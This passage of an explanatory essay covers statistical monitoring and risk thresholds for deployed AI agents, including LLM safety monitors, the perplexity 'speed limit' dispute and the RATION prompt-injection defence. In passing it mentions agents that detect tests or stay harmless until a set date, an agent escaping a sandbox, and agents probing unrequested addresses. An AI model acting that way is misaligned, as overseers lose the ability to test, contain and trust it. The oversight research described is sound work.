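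$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(C) = \min_{c} \left\{ c + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - c,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

The minimum occurs at a value of $c$ that separates the worst cases from the rest. The second term then adds the average amount by which the worst cases exceed $c$.

Suppose one fleet has 100 incidents of cost 1 in 10,000 trips, and another has a single incident of cost 100 in 10,000 trips.

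| Summary | 100 incidents of cost 1 | One incident of cost 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per trip | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of any cost | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chance of a cost above 50 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Cost that 99.9% of trips do not exceed | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 0.1% of trips | 1 | 10 |

The worst 0.1% is ten trips. In the first fleet, each of them costs 1. In the second, one costs 100 and nine cost nothing, so they average 10. The cost that 99.9% of trips do not exceed is a quantile, called value at risk in finance, and it makes the second fleet look harmless. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) object in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* that quantiles often understate risk because they ignore how bad the most extreme cases are.

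CVaR separates the two fleets, but it is hard to estimate because it depends on so few trips. In a week of 400 trips, the second fleet has a 4% chance of showing its one bad incident. Otherwise, its record for the week is spotless. The same difficulty slows control. In the 2026 paper, the guaranteed gap between CVaR and its target shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, compared with $1/T$ for similar methods that control the average. After 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the guaranteed gap is 0.01 for CVaR and 0.0001 for the average.

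### How long it takes to rule out rare harm

Suppose a fleet has had no incidents at all. If the true rate is $p$ and trips are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trips in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To exclude a rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, the operator needs this chance to be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.01$ this gives $2.996/0.01005$, or 299 trips after rounding up. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the required number of trips is roughly $3/p$. One incident during those trips raises the requirement to 473.

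The calculation assumes that the operator hears of every incident. If only seven in nine are reported, as in the example week, the same conclusion requires about 385 trips without a report. The calculation also assumes that trips are independent and that the incident rate is constant. Fifty robots crossing the same foggy junction on the same afternoon provide much less information than fifty trips spread over a year, and a software update may make older trips irrelevant.

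Ruling out a rate of one broken leg per 100,000 trips takes about 300,000 trips without a broken leg, which is more than 14 years at 400 trips a week. Waiting that long is impractical, so estimates of severe harm have to rely on near misses and other early signs.

### Turning an imperfect signal into an alarm

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study the step from a signal to an alarm in language models. As the model writes, a verifier, usually a second model trained to judge such output, gives step $t$ a safety score $s_t$. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a fixed level $\lambda$:

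$$\Phi_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_k < \lambda \text{ for some } k \leq t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A higher $\lambda$ catches more unsafe outputs but also interrupts more safe ones. To choose it, Schirmer and colleagues use conformal risk control, a method that sets a cut-off from past cases with known answers. Take $n$ outputs known to be safe, and let $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ be the share of them that would set off the alarm. For a target false-alarm rate $\epsilon$, the method picks

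$$\hat{\lambda} = \max\left\{ \lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \epsilon \right\}.$$

If $k$ of the safe outputs set off the alarm, the left side equals $(k+1)/(n+1)$, as though the next safe output were certain to set it off too. With 99 safe outputs and a target of 5%, the alarm can flag at most four of them. With fewer than 19 safe outputs, no level meets the target.

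The guarantee holds on average over the sets of past cases the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still give too many false alarms. A stricter version keeps the false alarm rate within the target for all but a small chosen fraction of these sets, but it requires a lower $\lambda$ and leads to more missed detections. Both versions assume that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Drift breaks this assumption, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists many sources of drift, including users' prompts, the model, its tools and user feedback.

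Schirmer and colleagues report the monitor's false-alarm rate, its power (the share of unsafe outputs it flags) and its detection delay (how much of an unsafe output the model has produced when the alarm comes). On mathematics problems, the calibrated monitor kept false alarms within the target and flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. More elaborate monitors, which accumulate evidence from step to step, caught at least as many wrong solutions, but much later.

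The quality of the signal made a bigger difference. A verifier trained specifically to spot harmful text as it appears reached a power close to 1 on one dataset. The general safety classifier Llama Guard stayed below 0.8 on another, made up of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the trained verifier for mathematics with the writing model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation. Power fell from over 0.9 to about 0.5, even at a lenient false-alarm target of about 30%, which allows the monitor to interrupt roughly three in ten correct solutions.

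An operator who cares more about missed detections can calibrate $\lambda$ to limit those instead, but must then accept the resulting false alarms, which can be numerous when harm is rare. If 10 outputs in 10,000 are unsafe, a monitor with a power of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 5% raises 8 correct alarms and about 500 false ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites tests of PrefixGuard, a method for building agent monitors, on four benchmarks. These tests showed that a score can rank risky runs above safe ones and still give no usable first alert at a low false-alarm rate.

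The meaning of an automatic score also depends on context. Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very bad in a workplace conversation but acceptable in a historical study. They have people rate a sample of outputs, then choose the machine-score cut-off at which an upper confidence bound on the human-rated CVaR stays within the limit. With a large enough sample, the guarantee holds however poorly the machine's scores match the human ratings, though a poor match tends to make the system decline more requests. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to CVaR, but it still needs exchangeable cases and a loss that moves in only one direction as the cut-off rises.

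### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

An operator who checks the incident rate every week risks a false alarm each time. Suppose a fleet uses only the slow route, its true rate is 0.5 incidents per 100 trips, and every incident is detected. In a week of 400 trips, it has about a 5% chance of five or more incidents, which would put the estimate above the limit of 1 per 100 trips. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one such week is about 94%.

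Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed that repeated checking can make a textbook lower confidence bound unreliable. The bound should be wrong 10% of the time, and it met that standard when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed it as data came in, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. One remedy is to divide the 10% among the checks, giving later checks ever smaller shares. This controls false alarms but makes the monitor slow to detect real problems, because the division doesn't account for the data that successive checks share.

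A better method treats the evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against the claim that the fleet's risk is at most 0.01. Each trip multiplies the gambler's capital by

$$1 + w\,(c - 0.01),$$

where $c$ is 1 for an incident and 0 otherwise, and $w$ is the size of the bet. With $w = 3$, a clean trip multiplies the capital by 0.97 and an incident multiplies it by 3.97. If the true risk is exactly 0.01, the average multiplier is $0.99 \times 0.97 + 0.01 \times 3.97 = 1$, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. By a result called Ville's inequality, the capital then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anybody looks. An operator who raises the alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. On the fast route, with 4 incidents per 100 trips, the capital typically grows by about 2.6% a trip and reaches 20 after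 roughly 116 trips.

Statisticians call such guarantees anytime-valid. Podkopaev and Ramdas use them to test whether a deployed system has become worse than it was before release. Let $U$ be an upper bound on its risk before release, which holds with probability $1 - \delta_S$. Let $L_t$ be a lower bound on its average risk in the first $t$ cases after release, which holds for every $t$ at once with probability $1 - \delta_T$. If the operator tolerates an increase of $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$, the monitor raises an alarm when

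$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

While the true increase stays within the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if $L_t$ is too high or $U$ is too low. So the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$.

This test ignores changes in the data that don't harm the model's performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested an image classifier on pictures of handwritten digits that they had distorted in several ways. Only shifting the digits horizontally or vertically made the classifier consistently worse and set off the alarm, although people can still read shifted digits easily.

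The guarantee requires independent cases and costs with a known maximum, but it allows the distribution of cases to drift. When it drifts, though, the test tracks the average since release, which responds slowly. If a fleet spends a year at 0.5 incidents per 100 trips and then jumps to 2, its average takes another six months to pass 1. Podkopaev and Ramdas address this by starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least $1/\delta$ cases before a false alarm, where $\delta$ is the false-alarm probability of each test. At $\delta = 0.05$, that is only 20 trips. Guaranteeing an average of at least a year between a release and a false alarm would require a $\delta$ of about 1 in 20,800.

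A long average time before a false alarm can be misleading. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, constructs a monitor that nearly always raises an alarm immediately but otherwise waits so long that the average is still long. Limiting the chance of a false alarm within a stated period is safer.

### A few true labels and many synthetic ones

These tests need to know what really happened, and somebody has to find that out. Prediction-powered risk monitoring reduces the work by combining a few checked cases with many that a model has judged. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the risk at each step as

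$$\hat{R}_t = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde{c}_j + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( c_i - \eta\, \tilde{c}_i \right).$$

The first sum runs over $N$ unchecked cases and uses the costs the model assigns to them, $\tilde{c}$. The second runs over $n$ checked cases and corrects for the model's errors by comparing its assigned costs with the true costs $c$. The weight $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the model.

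Suppose a model reviews footage from 1,500 robot trips and marks 2% as incidents. On another 100 trips, the model marks three incidents and human reviewers confirm two. With $\eta = 1$, the estimate is $2\% + (2 - 3)/100 = 1\%$. The human reviews alone would give 2%, based on only 100 trips. The model's errors cancel out on average, however bad it is, if the checked trips are a fair sample of the current ones and $\eta$ depends only on earlier data. If reviewers check only trips that drew complaints, the correction is biased.

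Zhang and colleagues used this estimate in the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with 1 true label and 15 synthetic labels per step. In an image task with gradually increasing noise, the true risk passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised its alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the true labels raised its alarm at about step 800. In a question-answering task, the risk passed the limit at step 280, and the two monitors raised their alarms at about steps 500 and 530, respectively.

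These gains are modest and depend on the model that supplies the synthetic labels. The question-answering alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and a weight that adapted to its accuracy, but at step 528 with a small model and a fixed weight, hardly earlier than with no synthetic labels. A poor labelling model adds little information, while the correction widens the range of values the estimate can take, which loosens the bound. In most of these tests, Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a stricter setting would lengthen all the delays.

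*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) presents a method that needs no true labels after release. It also covers models that keep updating themselves, which makes it more relevant to learning agents. The test uses the model's uncertainty as a substitute for its errors. This further assumes that any increase in false warnings after release is no larger than the number of errors the uncertainty signal misses, which is hard to verify without true labels. In Zhang and colleagues' image test, this method never raised an alarm.

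### Late and missing reports

Cao calculates how much delay is unavoidable when an operator can check only a small share $b$ of trips and decides which ones from the results of earlier checks. To a first approximation, the worst-case delay is at least

$$\frac{\ln A}{h(r)} + \frac{1}{b}, \qquad h(r) = r \ln\frac{r}{\tau} + (1-r) \ln\frac{1-r}{1-\tau}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the limit and $r$ is the risk after the change. The parameter $A$ limits false alarms, so that the chance of one within $m$ trips is at most $m/A$. The quantity $h(r)$ is the fastest rate at which the gambler's capital can grow, so the first term is the time needed to gather evidence. The second term is the wait for the next check. If the operator checks every hundredth trip and the risk jumps just after a check, 99 trips go by before the next check.

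With $A = 100{,}000$ and a limit of 1 incident per 100 trips, gathering enough evidence takes about 444 trips if the fleet's rate jumps to 4 per 100. If the rate jumps to 2 per 100, it takes about 2,940 trips, or more than seven weeks. Checking only 1% of trips adds about 100 trips in either case. When the rate is only a little over the limit, most of the delay therefore comes from gathering evidence, and checking more often does little to shorten it.

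An operator can shorten the wait by watching the agent's inputs, which can be observed without a check, and checking more trips when they shift. The shift alone should not count as an alarm. Cao examined a model that predicts income from US survey data and had an error rate of 17.1% in California. The inputs in Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Letting input shifts trigger checks can remove the $1/b$ wait when a harmful change also alters the inputs. It can also waste checks, because a harmless shift may lead the monitor to request one on nearly every case.

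Some feedback never arrives because nobody can follow every case until its outcome is known. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) gives the examples of patients who need follow-up examinations and answers awaiting human review. Its method follows at most $K$ open cases at once, chooses at random which to follow and for how long, and gives more weight to results that were less likely to be observed. Similarly, an operator who investigates one trip in five at random can estimate the total number of incidents by counting each one found as five.

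Over $T$ rounds with delays of up to $d_{\max}$, their bound on the gap between actual and target risk shrinks in proportion to $(d_{\max}/T)^{K/(K+1)}$ when the monitor can keep $K$ cases open at once, and in proportion to $d_{\max}/T$ when it can follow every case. For 10,000 rounds and delays of up to 100, leaving out constants, that is 0.1 with one open case, 0.025 with four and 0.01 with no limit. Following a few cases at once can therefore give much of the benefit of following them all. But the weighting works only because the monitor makes the random choice itself and so knows the probabilities. Complaints can't be weighted this way, because nobody knows the probability that a pedestrian who jumped out of a robot's way will file one.

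Late reports can mislead in a similar way. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) shows that delays slow its monitor down without invalidating its guarantee, provided that the delay is independent of the outcome. That condition is doubtful for delivery robots. A customer may report a scratched car door the same evening, while the operator may first learn of a broken leg months later from a lawyer's letter. The most recent weeks then look safest because their serious injuries have not yet been reported.

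### When the setting changes the data

A calibrated cut-off also assumes that using it will not change the cases it applies to. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, consider a bank whose lending rules affect how people spend, which in turn changes the data the bank uses to predict defaults. Their procedure starts from the most cautious setting and relaxes it in steps. If $\lambda_{\text{old}}$ is the current setting and a lower $\lambda$ is less cautious, the next setting must satisfy

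$$\hat{R}(\lambda) + \text{margin for sampling error} + \kappa\,(\lambda_{\text{old}} - \lambda) \leq \alpha,$$

where $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the risk that $\lambda$ would have produced on data gathered under the old setting, and $\alpha$ is the risk limit. The last term on the left allows for people's reactions, so a bigger step needs a bigger margin.

The guarantee holds if $\kappa$ exceeds the true strength of the reaction. Li and colleagues concede that this strength is usually unknown and suggest estimating its range from knowledge of the field. Interventions can also prevent operators from collecting evidence. An operator who bars the robots from a street no longer learns how often they would have had incidents there.

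## Setting a risk threshold and deciding when it may move

The robot operator's limit of 1 incident per 100 trips is a choice. A limit of 0.4 would rule out both routes, since even the slow route causes 0.5 incidents per 100 trips. A limit of 5 would allow both and leave the regulator with nothing to do. Better estimates of risk cannot show where the limit belongs between those figures, or whether the operator should raise it next spring, when the robots have become popular and the weekly alarms a nuisance.

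### Thresholds on harm and thresholds on stand-ins

The operator's limit is a threshold on harm because it counts the incidents people want to avoid. The count rises only after incidents happen, and severe harm may take years to show up in it. Counting is no use for a harm too serious to allow even once. For such harms, a regulator sets its threshold on a proxy that it can measure earlier and expects to rise with the risk.

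*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) considers the extreme case of agents that might cause human extinction. Testing for that in the real world could cause the harm, and an agent may recognise an artificial test and behave well until it is over.

The most common stand-in is the computing power used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer then has extra duties, such as supplying technical documentation. Developers can estimate the figure before training begins with a common rule of thumb, $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data.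 For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives about $4 \times 10^{25}$.

Osogami accepts that training compute predicts the abilities of most existing language models fairly well, but calls the particular thresholds arbitrary. These thresholds also miss agents that get much of their ability from the computation they use to search and plan after training. Limiting that computation is difficult too, because agents can store results for later use or split the work among many copies. More efficient training makes training compute an even less reliable guide to ability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, the threshold some researchers had recommended for identifying dangerous models.

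Osogami would limit the number of actions an agent takes on its own. If runs of up to $T-1$ actions have carried very low risk in practice, the regulator treats runs of $T$ actions as low-risk and allows them. Once there is enough experience with $T$, it can consider $T+1$. This is practical because actions are easier to record than the state of the world. But the argument assumes that developers have already excluded harmful single actions, such as a command that deletes a company's records. Osogami also mentions agents that behave harmlessly until a preset date, and the regulator would keep raising the limit for such an agent until then.

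| What the threshold limits | Example | When the regulator can measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 incident per 100 trips | After the incidents | Rare, severe harm takes years to appear |
| Training compute | $10^{25}$ operations | Before training | Misses efficient training and later reasoning |
| Capability | A score on a hacking test | After training, before release | The agent may score below its real ability |
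| Length of autonomous operation | 1,000 actions without a human check | While the agent runs | One action can do great harm |

### Choosing the level

One approach is to require the agent to do no worse than people. If human couriers cause 2 incidents per 100 trips, the operator could argue for doubling the robots' limit to match. But a cheap agent often does far more work than people did. Robots with 1.5 incidents per 100 trips are safer per trip than the couriers, but if low prices lead to five times as many deliveries, the city would have nearly four times as many incidents. A fleet of robots also runs one policy, so it can fail on every street on the same day, while couriers make their mistakes separately.

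Another approach weighs harms against benefits. The fast route earns 4 more units of reward per trip than the slow one and causes 0.035 more incidents. It is therefore better if an average incident does less than $4/0.035$, or about 114 units, of harm. An operator thinking of scratched doors may put the harm at 20 units, far lower than one thinking of broken legs would. Even with an agreed figure, the operator and its customers get the gains while pedestrians suffer the injuries. The calculation also requires a probability for each harm, and the probabilities of the worst harms are the least certain.

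A regulator can also borrow a risk level that people already accept elsewhere. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), suggested that an industrial activity should impose at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year on a member of the public. Aircraft designers conventionally aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. These figures come from industries with different exposure and ways of gathering evidence. Demonstrating the aviation figure by observation alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. Aircraft engineers instead combine the measured failure rates of separate parts, but a learned policy seldom divides into parts with known failure rates.

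The comparison with people seems the most useful of these for frequent, minor harms, if the operator also limits the total number of incidents. None of them works well for a harm that has never happened.

### Developers' frameworks and the EU code

Developers of the most capable models mostly use thresholds on capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Its thresholds depend on how a model could contribute to such harm in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model has "Critical" capability if it could open up new routes, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development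 as well.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets the developers that sign it set their own risk thresholds. For each systemic risk, a developer defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also explain which tiers it considers acceptable and leave a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must either add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict, withhold or withdraw it. The $10^{25}$ figure in the Act therefore helps determine which developers have duties, and the tiers in the code determine when a developer must act.

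Some of the restraint in late 2026 had other triggers. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after completing a new frontier model before using it to improve later ones, whatever the model's test results. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and said that no particular security incident had prompted the delay. By contrast, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

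### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a stand-in that developers could share. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ to the token that actually comes next, its average loss over $n$ tokens is

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

and its perplexity is $e^{\ell}$. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, so a limit on capability is a floor that the loss may not go below.

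Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that training a predictor on a large body of text produces most of a model's intelligence, and that other methods largely put that intelligence to use. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own measurements with the argument. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, gives the log-perplexity, $\ell$, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with more recent models below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68 but acknowledges not knowing what they will be. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's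 written reasoning.

On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would need evidence of sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin notes that the post doesn't specify a first limit, who would check compliance or what the consequences of breaking the rules would be. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of proposing no limits. That is a fair description of the post as it stands, although a first limit tied to a defined monitoring test would be a real constraint.

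Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the data and the idea of shared measures, and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. But loss describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns from rewards to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

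Kaplan's best evidence is a comparison between models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Faisal reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between about 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of about 0.876 and scored only 137. A floor of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates its approximate minimum capability but not its maximum.

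Kaplan also objects that developers could respond by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

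Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, the first Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was a trick or honest research. Larsen and colleagues also worry that progress would build up behind the limit. Developers would keep discovering better training methods and could apply them all at once when the limit loosened, or thieves could steal them in the meantime.

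Comparing losses across developers is a smaller problem. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 12, but one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes the difference. Several OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment is easy, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily make a shared test set.

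Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against using perplexity as the only limit. However, Pachocki listed progress outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses and asked for other measurements too, so the two disagree less than the headlines suggest. Kaplan would also measure the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because it would provide more time and developers could amend it. It would be sensible to use loss as one trigger among several. A very low loss alone would require a closer look, but models with a high loss would still have to take the other tests.

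### Good reasons for moving a threshold, and drift

OpenAI's limits are meant to change, and a threshold that could never change would be a poor one. The operator may learn that only seven in nine incidents are reported. To keep the true rate at 1 per 100 trips, it should lower the threshold to 0.78 reported incidents per 100 trips. New evidence can also justify raising the threshold. If a review shows that nearly every recorded incident was a parcel brushing a hedge, the old limit was stricter than intended.

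Wider exposure usually calls for a tighter limit. At 400 trips a week, 1 incident per 100 trips means 4 incidents a week. At 4,000 trips, the same limit allows 40. If the city will accept a total of $H$ incidents a week from $N$ trips, the limit per trip has to be

$$B = \frac{H}{N},$$

which falls to 0.1 per 100 trips when the fleet grows tenfold and $H$ stays at 4. The city may decide that ten times the deliveries justify more incidents, but it should make that decision openly. Leaving the limit per trip alone makes it by default.

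Drift occurs when the limit is raised without such a reason, perhaps because alarms are tiresome, a launch date is near, or the agent keeps crossing it. It can help to ask whether the regulator would have accepted the same reason before the alarm. Competition makes this harder to judge. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is making the adjustment, and judge that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. This is partly reasonable, because one developer's restraint prevents less harm if the same capability is available elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others' relaxed requirements as grounds for relaxing its own.

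### A threshold that rises when the agent crosses it

*RATION*, the monitor that intercepts an agent's tool calls, has a rule that looks like drift written into software. It limits the total number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact a third party, and the number of tokens used. Each threshold starts at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs of similar tasks. Each time the agent reaches one and has to reconsider, that threshold grows by half, so after $n$ interventions it stands at

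$$B_n = 1.5^{\,n} B_0,$$

or about 7.6 times its starting level after five. If the limit starts at 20 calls, an agent that makes 1,000 calls gets ten requests to reconsider and never meets a fixed cap on the total.

The paper's reason, to avoid repeated interruptions, makes sense because about 5% of harmless runs will exceed any one of the starting thresholds, and up to 15% will exceed at least one of the three. A hard stop would ruin many legitimate tasks, especially those in which the agent discovers more work along the way. Tool Filter, a strict rival defence, cut successful attacks to 11.2% on DTap, the hardest of the four benchmarks, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 65.7% to 27.3%.

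The attacks hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file. On DTap, *RATION* reduced their success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% and raised task completion under attack to 69.1%. On the other three benchmarks, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded. In a test without an attacker, where a missing web page could lead agents to probe addresses nobody had asked for, 83.3% of undefended runs became unsafe, compared with 25% under the best rival defence and none under *RATION*.

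Most of the protection came from fixed rules. On the AgentDyn benchmark, constraints taken from the user's request, such as who may receive an email, cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. A list of permitted tools lowered it further to 5.9%. Adding the moving thresholds lowered it to 1.4%, but task completion under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the telecommunications part of DTap, the moving thresholds did not change the attack success rate, which stayed at 6.4%. Starting them at the 80th percentile or at the highest recorded value changed the results very little. The main experiments do not test the factor of 1.5 separately, so the good overall results are weak evidence for that rule.

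The damage is limited because the monitor draws up a new policy for each task, so one long run does not loosen the limits for the next, and because the fixed rules stay in force throughout. But a request that fits no known category gets every available tool and the highest thresholds of any category, even though the regulator has the least experience with such requests. And if an operator later recalculates the 95th percentile from runs that the monitor had allowed to continue, the starting threshold may gradually rise too.

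A small change would cap the threshold while keeping it flexible. The first intervention could raise it by half of $B_0$, with each later increase half the previous one, so that the threshold never reaches $2B_0$ however often the agent crosses it. The operator could also refer the case to a person after the third intervention, and *RATION* suggests asking the user for confirmation as a possible extension.

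### Loosening review in Utah

In a trial approved by Utah, physician oversight of an AI system loosens as the system treats more patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the system, from Nolla Health, which prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions after the system has made them. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

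Announcing the stages in advance guards against drift, because nobody can invent a reason to relax after seeing the results. But the evidence behind each stage is modest. If errors are independent and physicians always detect them, 100 error-free cases rule out only error rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, and 500 rule out rates above about 0.6%. With one error in the first 100 cases, rates of up to about 4.7% would remain possible.

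Reaching the 100th patient without a serious error is therefore a stronger reason to loosen review than just reaching the 100th patient. Review can also miss later harm. A physician reading the file can spot an unsuitable cream, but not a skin reaction that begins three weeks afterwards.

Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on the drugs and on how many people take them. Among 10,000 patients, it would mean 60 wrong prescriptions. That may be tolerable for a cream that irritates the skin, but it would be alarming for a blood thinner. The pilot lets the system choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and this restriction probably improves safety more than the first 100 approvals do. Results from these treatments would be weak evidence about whether the system could safely prescribe other kinds of drug.

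The weekly sample has to be large enough to detect any later decline. If physicians checked ten cases a week, they would need almost a year to collect another 500, and a system update in the meantime would make the earlier cases less informative. A sound schedule would restart the count after a substantial update and return to full review after a serious error.

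## Changing the policy during training by putting a price on violations

Once the operator has set a limit of 1 incident per 100 trips, a developer has to produce a robot that stays within it and still earns as much as possible. The developer can do this by penalizing the agent for incidents during training. The penalty per unit of cost is called the penalty weight, $\lambda$. The robot stays on the fast route if $\lambda$ is too low and never leaves the slow one if it is too high. Nobody knows the right value in advance, so most methods learn it along with the policy.

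### From a limit to a price

Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected reward per trip under policy $\pi$, and let $J_C(\pi)$ be its expected cost, measured here in incidents per 100 trips. With a limit of $B = 1$, the constrained problem is

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \leq B.$$

The Lagrangian combines the reward and the limit in one number:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - B\big), \qquad \lambda \geq 0.$$

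Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make this number as small as possible. If the policy is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the plain reward. If the policy is over the limit, the opponent can make the number as low as it likes by raising $\lambda$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one that earns the most reward within the limit.

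Training reverses the order, because the price comes first and the agent responds to it. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, cite a 2019 proof that there is no gap between the two versions in constrained decision processes. The delivery robot shows the same thing on a small scale. At price $\lambda$, always taking the fast route is worth $10 - 3\lambda$ and always taking the slow route is worth $6 + 0.5\lambda$. The agent takes the better of the two, and the price that makes the better one as small as possible is where the lines cross:

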